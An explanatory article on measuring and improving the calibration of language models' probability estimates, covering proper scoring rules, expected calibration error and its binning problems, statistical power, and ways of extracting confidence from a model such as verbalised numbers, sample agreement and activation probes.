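# Calibrating a Model's Probability Estimates against Expert Judgements and Real-World Outcomes

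## What a calibrated probability is

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, on about 10% of the days when she gives a 10% chance, and so on for every other probability she gives. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the usual way of displaying calibration to tables that meteorologists had drawn up by 1920.

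Calibration has a new use now that people consult language models, programs that learn to predict text, on almost any question. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that two models may each answer 90% of questions correctly and still differ a great deal in practice. If one of them attaches low confidence to the answers it gets wrong, its user knows which answers to check. Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports of nine recent model families and found dozens of benchmark results but no measurement of calibration, though they present this as an illustration, not a complete survey.

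A developer can correct a model's probabilities, or train the model to give better ones, by comparing them with expert judgements or real-world outcomes. Either comparison requires a definition of calibration and a way to score forecasts.

### Definition and reliability diagram

Let p be the stated probability and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecasts are calibrated if

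P(Y = 1 | p) = p

for every value of p that the forecaster uses. In words: take all the cases that received the number p, and a share p of them turn out true. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the same definition and add a useful way to think about it. Imagine a second world in which a coin weighted exactly as the forecaster stated decides each event. If the forecaster is calibrated, nobody who sees only the forecasts and the outcomes can tell the real world from the imagined one.

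Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 30% probability. Forecaster B gives 30 of the events a 90% probability, and 24 of those happen. B gives the other 70 events a 10% probability, and 6 of those happen. A is perfectly calibrated on this record, while B is slightly miscalibrated, because the events B put at 90% happened 80% of the time and those B put at 10% happened 8.6% of the time.

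A reliability diagram shows how well forecasts are calibrated. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability, then plots the share of events that happened in each bin against the bin's average forecast. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A has a single point, at (0.30, 0.30). B has two, at (0.90, 0.80) and (0.10, 0.086), both below the diagonal, so B overstates the chances. When forecasters use many different probabilities, the analyst has to choose the bin boundaries. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the two common choices, bins of equal width on the probability scale and bins with equal numbers of cases.

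The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across the bins, weighted by how many forecasts each bin holds:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |observed frequency in b − average forecast in b|

For A the ECE is 0. For B it is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.014, which comes to 0.04.

### Why calibration is not enough

A is the better forecaster by this measure, but A's forecasts don't help anyone who already knows that about 30% of such events happen. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and an event without it costs $5, so the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability exceeds 20%. Someone who follows A takes it every time and spends $100, as would someone who knew only the 30% rate. Someone who follows B takes it 30 times and suffers 6 unprotected events, for a total cost of $60.

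Gopalan and Hu note that a forecaster who always states the average is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who knows the true probability of every event. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the aim of forecasting as maximizing sharpness, or how concentrated the forecasts are, subject to calibration. They give the example of a "climatological" forecast, which states the long-run average for the date and place. It is calibrated by construction but often too vague to help.

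A lacks discrimination, also known as resolution, which is how well the probabilities separate cases that turn out true from those that do not. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. B's record contains 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The true case has the higher probability in 1,536 of them and the two are tied in 528, so B's AUROC is 1,800 / 2,100, or 0.86. A gives every case the same probability, so every pair is tied and its AUROC is 0.5, the value for pure chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If B had said 51% and 50% in place of 90% and 10%, its forecasts would have been nearly useless as probabilities, but its AUROC would still be 0.86.

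Calibration makes it safe to act on forecasts as stated, which ranking alone cannot do. Gopalan and Hu prove that if forecasts are calibrated, a decision maker who treats each one as the true probability does at least as well as with any other rule based on those forecasts alone, whatever the costs. B's small calibration error can make this approach worse than ignoring the forecast. Suppose the precaution costs 17 and the unprotected event costs 20, so the precaution is worth taking only when the probability is above 85%. When B forecasts 90%, its customer takes the precaution and pays 17, but the event actually happens 80% of the time, so the expected loss without the precaution is only 16.

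### Proper scoring rules

A single score that reflects both properties has existed since 1950, when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed one. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing after half a century of controversy among meteorologists over how to grade a forecast. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

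Brier = average of (p − Y)²

Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. A scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. B's forecasts are on the right side of 50% in 88 cases, with a penalty of 0.01 each, and on the wrong side in 12, with a penalty of 0.81 each, so B's average score is 0.106.

According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A score with this property is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it believes. The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Let q be the probability that the forecaster believes and p the one it states. The expected penalty is

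q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so forecasters raise their expected penalty by reporting anything other than their actual belief, q. Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. With the absolute difference |p − Y|, the expected penalty is q + p(1 − 2q), which is linear in p, so a forecaster who believes 30% minimizes it by reporting 0%.

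The log score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is at most zero, and values closer to zero are better. (Many authors put a minus sign in front and minimise it.) Its particular feature is the treatment of confident errors, for which the penalty has no limit. Add a Forecaster C who sorts the events exactly as B does but says 99.9% and 0.1%:

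| | A: always 30% | B: 90% or 10% | C: 99.9% or 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.106 | 0.120 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.61 | −0.37 | −0.83 |

The Brier score ranks C well ahead of A, but the log score ranks C behind A because its penalties for C's twelve errors at odds of a thousand to one outweigh everything C got right. Both scores are proper, so under either one the forecaster with the true probabilities comes first in the long run. But as Waghmare and Ziegel note, different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and no rule is neutral. The choice of rule depends on how much harm a confident error does in the application. The choice also matters when developers use the score as a training reward.

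### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how calibration and discrimination combine in the Brier score. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the score into three terms:

Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210, and no forecaster can change it. Resolution is the weighted average squared distance between the frequency in each group of forecasts and the overall frequency. Reliability, in spite of its name, is an error term: the weighted average squared distance between the stated probability and the frequency in the group. For B,

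- resolution = 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.30)² + 0.7 × (0.086 − 0.30)² = 0.107
- reliability = 0.3 × (0.90 − 0.80)² + 0.7 × (0.10 − 0.086)² = 0.003

and 0.210 − 0.107 + 0.003 = 0.106, as before. For A the last two terms are both zero. The identity is exact when all forecasts in a group are the same number; with wider bins there are small leftover terms. Bröcker later proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that proper scores in general split in this way.

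The decomposition is useful in practice because the two parts need different remedies. Someone who learned from past records that events B gives 90% happen 80% of the time could correct the numbers without knowing anything about the events, and would improve B's score by 0.003. Relabelling B's numbers can't improve the score further, because that would require B to tell the events apart better.

### Answers, events, ignorance and chance

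A language model's probability can be an answer confidence, which is the probability that its own answer to a question is correct, or an event forecast, which is the probability that something will happen in the world. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured answer confidence by asking 15 models 200 unpublished four-choice questions, each requiring an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) measured event forecasts with questions such as whether the official report for March 2026 would show a yearly rise of at least 4.0% in US consumer prices.

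The same formulas apply to event forecasts and answer confidence, but comparing forecasters is harder with answer confidence. Two models forecasting the same event have the same Y, but when they answer a question, Y is whether *that model's* answer is right, so each model has its own outcomes and its own uncertainty term. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations. In the results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, for example, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% of answers right and had a Brier score of 0.103. The one human volunteer got 70.5% right but had nearly the same score, 0.105. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, the model would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. So the stated confidence improved the model's score by 0.040 and the volunteer's by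 0.103. The volunteer's confidence was much more informative about which answers were wrong, which the Brier scores alone don't show. (One person with a minute per question and internet access is no basis for a claim about people in general.) For the same reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues are a little loose in reading a low Brier score as good calibration, since the score partly reflects accuracy.

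Probabilities also differ in where the doubt comes from. One question in *Confidence Bench* asks for the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. If a model assigns its answer a probability of 25%, the doubt comes from ignorance, and a photograph would remove it. With the next roll of a fair die, the doubt comes from chance, and no available information will improve on one in six. Researchers call the first kind epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty. In work on language models, including that of Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, aleatoric uncertainty also covers ambiguity in the question. Most event forecasts involve both kinds. Next month's inflation figure, for example, depends partly on events that have already happened but are unknown to the forecaster, and partly on events that have not happened yet.

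Calibration measures do not distinguish doubt due to randomness from doubt due to the forecaster's own limits. A forecaster who gives a 25% probability to claims about kiosks and to guesses at the suit of a card drawn from a shuffled pack is calibrated if a quarter of each turn out true. A poor Brier score does not distinguish the two kinds of doubt either because, as Gopalan and Hu observe, a large squared error may mean that the world is random, or that it is orderly but too complicated for the model. B's 12 errors might be bad luck that nobody could have foreseen, or events that a better-informed forecaster would have called correctly, and we could tell only if such a forecaster came along.

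### Two standards for a single case

Suppose a program examines a scan and gives a 40% probability that a tumour is malignant, while an experienced doctor looks at the same scan and says 25%. A biopsy later shows that the tumour is malignant. This does not show that the program was right and the doctor wrong, because a malignant tumour is compatible with a true probability of 25%, 40% or 90%. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. The biopsy result is still a small piece of evidence in favour of the program, which gets the better Brier score on this case (0.36 against 0.56).

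Gopalan and Hu begin their survey with this difficulty. The data contain the outcome of a case but never its true probability, if it has one. They also note that two forecasters can both be calibrated while giving different probabilities for the same day, such as 60% and 30%. Each number is an average over the days that the forecaster groups together, and the two forecasters group days differently. For the same reason, a forecaster can be calibrated overall but badly off for a subgroup. Gopalan and Hu's example is a disease predictor that works for patients in general but fails for those with a particular medical history, who are too few to affect the overall result much. A stricter condition, multicalibration, requires calibration within each of many such groups, which makes the averages narrower but still doesn't give the probability of an individual case.

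Unlike an outcome, an expert's judgement is available before the event, and even where no outcome will ever be recorded. It can give a probability for the individual case rather than a yes or no, and the expert can explain it. But it is still an estimate. If the program gives 40% and the doctor 25%, at least one of them is wrong, and comparing them doesn't show which. Close agreement doesn't prove them right either, since both may have learned from the same mistaken textbook. The natural way to test whether an expert should serve as the standard is to score a long series of the expert's past judgements against outcomes.

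Outcomes are the final test of calibration, but only across many estimates and only for questions that somebody can settle. Turtel and colleagues built their questions from news reports and had to discard those that later reports did not resolve unambiguously.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Scores can take more questions than one might guess to show which of two forecasters is better. Suppose that every event in a set has a true probability of 0.3, and that one forecaster says 0.3 each time while another says 0.2. If the penalty is the squared error, they receive 0.49 and 0.64 when an event happens, so the better forecaster leads by 0.15. When it does not happen, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.04, and the better forecaster trails by 0.05. The average lead is 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01, but the standard deviation of the lead on a single question is about 0.09, nine times as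 large.

Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.092/√n. A lead of 0.01 equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when n is about 336. Even with that many questions, the experiment has only a 50% chance of reaching the threshold, because the observed lead falls below its average half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes about twice as many questions.

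Turtel and colleagues had 965 test questions, of which 28.5% resolved yes, so always forecasting that base rate would have scored 0.204. Their language model scored 0.186 before training, and the best trained version scored 0.1648. They checked this improvement with a bootstrap, drawing 2,000 new sets of questions at random from the original set to see how much the difference varied, and found it significant at the 1% level. The runner-up scored 0.1653, however. The difference of 0.0005 between the two trained versions is one-twentieth of the gap in the example above, and it would be unwise to rank them on it. Turtel and colleagues also sampled five forecasts for each question, which gave them 4,825 forecasts but still only 965 outcomes. Their bootstrap rightly keeps each question's five forecasts together. Questions that depend on the same piece of news are not independent either, so a test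 set with many of them has fewer independent outcomes than questions.

Measures of calibration are subject to the same noise. A forecaster whose 90% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will still see 24 or fewer of 30 come true about 7% of the time, so B's apparent overconfidence may be bad luck. Chance gaps between forecasts and outcomes can only raise ECE, because it adds their absolute values. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 90% for 30 events and 10% for 70 would have an ECE of about 0.03 on average, which is hardly distinguishable from B's 0.04.

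### ECE and the choice of bins

ECE also depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Gopalan and Hu give an extreme case, here with numbers added. Half of the cases are always false and receive a forecast of 49.9%, and the other half are always true and receive 50.1%. With two equal bins, the boundary at 50% separates the two forecasts, and the ECE is 0.499. With three, both forecasts land in the middle bin, where the average forecast and the frequency are both 50%, and the ECE is 0. Adding more bins does not help, because the ECE keeps jumping as the number of bins alternates between odd and even. Binning matters less in real data, but it can still change the picture. *Calibrate* (2022) shows reliability diagrams for a classifier of breast cancer data that change considerably when the number of bins goes from 8 to 10.

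ECE is not a proper score, either. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are all different and lie between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster states each probability exactly. Without bins, each forecast forms its own group with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, so the measured ECE is at least one third. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets an ECE close to zero. Binning reduces the problem, but *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) notes that an incentive to misreport remains. Training or selecting models on ECE alone therefore rewards them for behaving like Forecaster A.

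Several alternatives replace hard bins with something smoother:

- The smooth calibration error compares forecasts and outcomes only through functions that change gradually with the forecast, so that a shift from 50% to 50.1% cannot move it much.
- SmoothECE, the proposal of Błasiok and Nakkiran, takes a weighted average over neighbouring forecasts and sets the width of the neighbourhood by a fixed rule, so that the analyst has nothing to choose. It comes with a smoothed reliability diagram.
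- *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) studies a version that smooths on the logit scale, that is, the scale of log-odds.
- The averaged two-bin error of Hartline and colleagues cuts the scale once at a random point, squares the total error on each side, adds the two, and averages over all possible cuts. It is truthful in the sense in which the Brier score is, and unlike the Brier score it shrinks towards zero for a calibrated forecaster as the sample grows.

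Most studies still report binned ECE. Błasiok and Nakkiran suspect this is partly because readers can see it directly in the diagram. Turtel and colleagues and ffrench-Constant and colleagues both use ten bins, and the latter also include the smoothed diagrams in an appendix. ECEs from two studies are comparable only if the bins match and the numbers of cases are similar enough for the upward bias to be about the same.

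## Ways of getting a probability from a language model

The Brier score, ECE and AUROC are all computed from probabilities, but a language model produces text. There are several ways to get a probability from it, and they can give very different numbers for the same question. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) includes an example in which a model answers a nine-option question about what advertising regulators tell advertisers to avoid. The model chose the same option every time, but its confidence was 98% when the prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, 95% when it asked for the two best guesses, and 60% when it asked for a distribution over all nine options.

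### The probability of the answer tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the simplest readout uses these probabilities directly. The model receives a question x, writes some reasoning r, and then writes an answer made of the tokens a₁ to a_L. The confidence is the product

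P(a₁ | x, r) × P(a₂ | x, r, a₁) × … × P(a_L | x, r, a₁, …, a_{L−1})

This is the probability that the model would write exactly this answer after writing that reasoning. In a multiple-choice test, where each option has one label, it may be a reasonable stand-in for the probability that the answer is right.

With free-form answers, the readout can understate the model's confidence because the same answer has many wordings. Suppose a model gives 40% to "FBI", 35% to "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and 25% to "CIA". The FBI gets 75% in total, but the readout for "FBI" is 40%. Long answers also get low probabilities because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists variants that adjust for length, such as the length-normalised likelihood. These make long and short answers comparable, but the result is no longer the probability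 of an event, and they still don't add up the probabilities of different wordings.

Reasoning causes a different problem, because the token probability then measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning and leaves out any doubt about the reasoning itself. In the advertising example, the model had already concluded that only option I fitted, so it was almost certain to output the letter "I". Wang and colleagues tested this readout with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on MedXpertQA, a set of hard medical questions. The model got 17.6% right and its Brier score was 0.810, slightly better than the 0.824 it would have scored by claiming 100% for every answer.

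One remedy is to read the probabilities before the reasoning starts. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to forecast news events. The researchers gave the model an empty reasoning block, took its eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, and measured how spread out they were. When the 302 test questions were divided into thirds by this spread, the immediate answer was right 54% of the time in the most concentrated third, 35% in the middle third and 9% in the most spread-out third. Reasoning then raised the leading answer's probability on 67% of questions, but it corrected only 4% of the answers that were initially wrong.

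### The probability of "True"

A second prompt can show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. The probability the model assigns to the token "True" is usually called P(True). Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method in 2022. It deals with the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways, because the model replies with one word however long the original answer is.

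Even that word has several written forms, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses the highest-scoring form of each word:

P(True) = σ(highest score among forms of "True" − highest score among forms of "False")

The scores are logits, the raw values that the model converts into probabilities, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the forms instead. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* examined the vocabularies of ten models. In French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, at least one word of the translated pair takes several tokens in most of these vocabularies, so the probability of the first token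 would score only the beginning of the word.

P(True) measures how strongly a model tends to label an answer true, so a model that labels almost everything true will give high probabilities to its errors too. How well it works depends heavily on the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compared P(True) with the average likelihood of the answer's tokens on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. P(True) had the better Brier score for Phi-2 (about 0.21 against 0.27) and a slightly worse one for Qwen-1.5B (about 0.29 against 0.27).

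### A verbalised number

The most direct method is to ask the model for a probability. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model the question and its proposed answer and asks for a score from 0 to 100, which the experimenter divides by 100. This method works for any kind of answer, including a computer program or an essay. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that it is also the usual method for event forecasts.

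A verbalised probability is text like the rest of the reply, and nothing in how the model generates it ties it to a frequency. It is usually too high, but it can still separate correct answers from incorrect ones well. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to models from two families and found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated probabilities. When they asked again about the same fixed answers with equivalent prompts, the probabilities moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. For 4% to 9% of answers, the probability crossed an 80% threshold, which could have changed whether someone checked the answer. Sometimes there is no number to use. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested gpt-4.1-mini on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and could extract a probability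 in only 3 of 50 cases.

A hybrid method uses token probabilities to make a stated confidence more precise. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts the confidence with "0." and reads the probability of each possible next digit, then averages the midpoints of the ten corresponding intervals, weighted by those probabilities. If the model splits its probability equally between 8 and 9, the confidence is the average of 0.85 and 0.95, or 0.90, whereas an ordinary reply would show only one of the two digits.

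### Agreement between repeated samples

Another approach is to ask the same question many times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, group the answers that mean the same thing, and take the share of the largest group. If 8 of 10 replies to the advertising question gave option I, the confidence would be 80%. Each reply contains its own reasoning, so the share can reflect doubt that no longer shows in the token probabilities once a single chain of reasoning has reached an answer. This takes ten replies instead of one, and ten is still a small sample. For an answer that the model gives 80% of the time, the standard error of the share is about 13 percentage points.

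The share of samples that agree measures how consistent the model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra samples per question from two models. All three repeated the wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

The share of samples that agree also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Sarfati and colleagues sampled ten forecasts for each of 296 questions from the smaller Eternis-Forecaster 8B at ten temperatures. Average agreement fell steadily from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at the highest. Accuracy stayed at about 37% over most of that range, and average stated confidence stayed at about 50%. The experimenter can therefore change the share with almost no effect on accuracy, and there is no obvious reason to treat the share at any one temperature as the model's probability.

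Agreement can still be very informative when answers are short and easy to compare. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared ten-sample agreement with stated confidence. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, agreement was much better for Qwen3.5-397B, with an AUROC of 0.919 against 0.827 and an ECE of 0.036 against 0.196. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, stated confidence was better for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an AUROC of 0.851 against 0.749. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so for programming tasks the researchers measured how similar the ten programs were. This similarity ranked correct programs above incorrect ones fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.742 to 0.804, but the ECE was between 0.26 and 0.39, which is not surprising because textual similarity is not a probability. Zhang and colleagues judged ten repetitions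 impractical for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps.

### A verbalised distribution over all candidates

A prompt for one answer and one probability lets the model ignore the alternatives. Asking for its two best guesses makes it name an alternative, but the two probabilities can add up to more than 100%. In the advertising example, they were 95% and 35%. Wang and colleagues ask for a list of candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 100%. For open questions, the list must include "None of the above", whose probability covers every answer the model has not listed. They take the candidate with the highest probability as the answer and its probability as the confidence.

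They tested the three prompts on three multiple-choice datasets (MedQA, MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA) and two with open answers (HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and MedCaseReasoning, which asks for diagnoses). The ECEs below are averages over each group:

| Model | Questions | One number | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | multiple choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
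| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | open | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| GPT-4.1 | multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1 | open | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |

Accuracy barely changed, and AUROC also rose, from 0.648 to 0.760 for GPT-4.1 on the multiple-choice sets. Both parts of the instruction matter. Removing "None of the above" raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's ECE on open questions from 0.331 to 0.501, and removing the requirement to sum to 1 raised its ECE on multiple choice from 0.202 to 0.391. Dividing the unconstrained numbers by their total afterwards lowered the ECE to 0.145, which is better than when the model made them sum to 1 itself, but AUROC was lower (0.645 against 0.670). The gain in ECE came from the hardest questions, where dividing reduces the model's severe overconfidence.

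Asking for a distribution can make calibration worse. On MedQA, where GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the questions correctly, its ECE was 0.073 with a distribution and 0.053 with a single number. On OlympiadBench, asking Qwen3-4B-Instruct for a distribution lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and raised its ECE from 0.239 to 0.305. Wang and colleagues suggest that a calculation leads to one result and leaves few plausible alternatives to list. Training the model on the new format recovered most of the loss.

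The probabilities a model gives to answers other than its top one may also be unreliable. The main results are based only on the top answer, but an appendix reports scores for all the probabilities together, using a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 1.190 on MedXpertQA, which is worse than giving equal probability to each of n options, since that would score 1 − 1/n, which is always below 1.

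### A classifier on the model's activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input and estimates whether the answer is correct. The model itself does not change. The probes of Sarfati and colleagues first pool the activations X of all tokens into a summary φ(X) and then compute

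p = σ(W · φ(X) + b)

Training fits the weights W and the constant b by minimising the log loss on answers already marked right or wrong. The summary can be a plain average, an average that gives more weight to some tokens, or a table of how pairs of features vary together across the text, as in a covariance probe.

Sarfati and colleagues work at Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, and Eternis, which built the forecasters. They trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B using about 52,000 questions from OpenForesight, a dataset of questions written from news reports. A typical question is where the first court hearing in a certain case will take place. The model gives an answer and a probability, so the probability is answer confidence about a future event. The test set had 302 questions with ten replies each. The best probe, a covariance probe on layer 21 of 36, had an ECE of 0.044,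 compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. When the model stated a probability of about 93%, its answer was right 70% of the time.

However, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the stated probability did, with almost identical AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe had also been trained on thousands of outcomes, while the stated probability was uncorrected. A recalibration map, a function fitted on past cases that would turn 93% into about 70%, might have closed much of the gap without access to activations.

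Two other models provide better evidence that activations contain something extra. For GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on 11,835 replies and tested them on 2,960:

| | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Recalibration that keeps the forecasts in the same order cannot raise AUROC, so it could not have produced the gains in the first two columns. Some of the gain may come from leakage, because the reasoning given to the probe often contains a draft answer or probability. When Sarfati and colleagues removed replies with such drafts, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero.

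Probes may largely be detecting how difficult the question is. Probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B already reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At that point all ten replies to a question share the same activations, so the probe cannot distinguish a good reply from a bad one. Probes also do worse on unfamiliar material. On questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the 8B model's probe had an ECE of 0.140, three times its value on the main test set but still below the 0.178 of the stated probabilities.

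Sarfati and colleagues also used a probe to check the written reasoning. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt, and in 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases, the reasoning changed no more than it ordinarily does between samples, but the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. Their description of the probe as a lie detector seems too strong, since comparing the two stated probabilities reveals the change without a probe. The result shows that the written reasoning can leave out evidence that affected the stated probability.

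### Comparing the readouts

For the advertising question, the readouts might give the following confidences in option I. The two verbalised values come from Wang and colleagues, and the values marked with an asterisk are invented for illustration.

| Readout | Confidence in I | What it measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens | 99%* | how surely "I" follows the reasoning | token probabilities |
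| P(True) | 85%* | how readily the model approves "I" | token probabilities |
| Verbalised number | 98% | the number it writes next to its answer | text only |
| Sample agreement | 80%* | how often it would choose "I" again | text only, many replies |
| Verbalised distribution | 60% | the share it writes for "I" among nine options | text only |
| Activation probe | 70%* | how often similar activations went with right answers | the model's internals and marked answers |

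Even if option I is correct, one question cannot show which readout is best calibrated. Over many questions, the ranking depends on the model. On MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues found that P(True) was the worst of their readouts for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with an AUROC of 0.535 and an ECE of 0.323. For Mistral-3.2-24B-Instruct it was the best, with an AUROC of 0.735 and an ECE of 0.092, ahead of the verbalised distribution (0.723 and 0.129). Earlier studies also disagree about whether stated numbers or token probabilities are better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* finds that the result can depend on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers are the same.

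Users of closed models, which are available only through a company's service, have fewer options. They can always ask for a number or a distribution, or pay for repeated samples. Most services for frontier models do not offer token probabilities, according to Zhang and colleagues, who could compute P(True) for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open Qwen3.5 but not for Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Probes require access to a model's activations, so in practice they are limited to open models and to the developers of closed ones.

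Because the readouts measure different things, a correction learned for one does not necessarily fix another. The map that turns Eternis-Forecaster's stated 93% into 70% does not apply to the share of agreeing samples, which changes with the temperature. Improvements can carry over between related readouts. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* trained models to state better numbers and found that the digit-probability readout improved too, as did a score that averages the stated numbers of agreeing samples, whose ECE fell from 0.176 to 0.097. But both are built from the verbalised number, so their improvement is little evidence that P(True), plain agreement or probes would also improve. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether training a model to state better probabilities would sharpen or degrade the signal in its activations. A developer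 who trains one readout therefore has to test any other separately before relying on it.

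## How language models are miscalibrated, and why

A language model's calibration depends on how it was trained, how its probabilities are obtained and how hard the questions are. The most encouraging results come from base models, which have only learned to predict text. When researchers group a base model's replies to a question by meaning, the share of replies in the largest group is often close to the probability that that group's answer is right.

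### Base models and the meanings of their answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 replies to each question and measured confidence by how much the replies agreed. All replies that mean "Paris", for example, form one group however they are worded, and the model counts as correct if the largest group has the right answer. They sampled at temperature 1, where the model draws each token with exactly the probability it has computed. This temperature makes sense for a base model because it gives the distribution that training has shaped.

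The theoretical argument starts from the training loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed. Suppose that whenever the largest group has a share of 70%, its answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its loss by shifting probability away from that group until its share is 60%, and scaling up all other answers in proportion. The average saving per question would be

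0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no correction of this kind would lower its loss.

Two more steps connect the theorem to real models, and for both, only weaker claims have been proved. One is the assumption that pre-training leaves no easy improvement unused. The other concerns which improvements are easy. A model writes token by token, so to make answers that mean "Paris" less likely, it has to start adjusting at the first token. It can do this only if it can already predict how often its replies will mean "Paris", though it doesn't need to predict whether that answer is right.

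The argument leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated over meanings when they answer directly, in a word or a sentence. Calibration may fail after reinforcement learning, which does not minimise this loss. It may also fail when a model reasons step by step, because a model that needs the reasoning to reach its answer cannot predict that answer beforehand.

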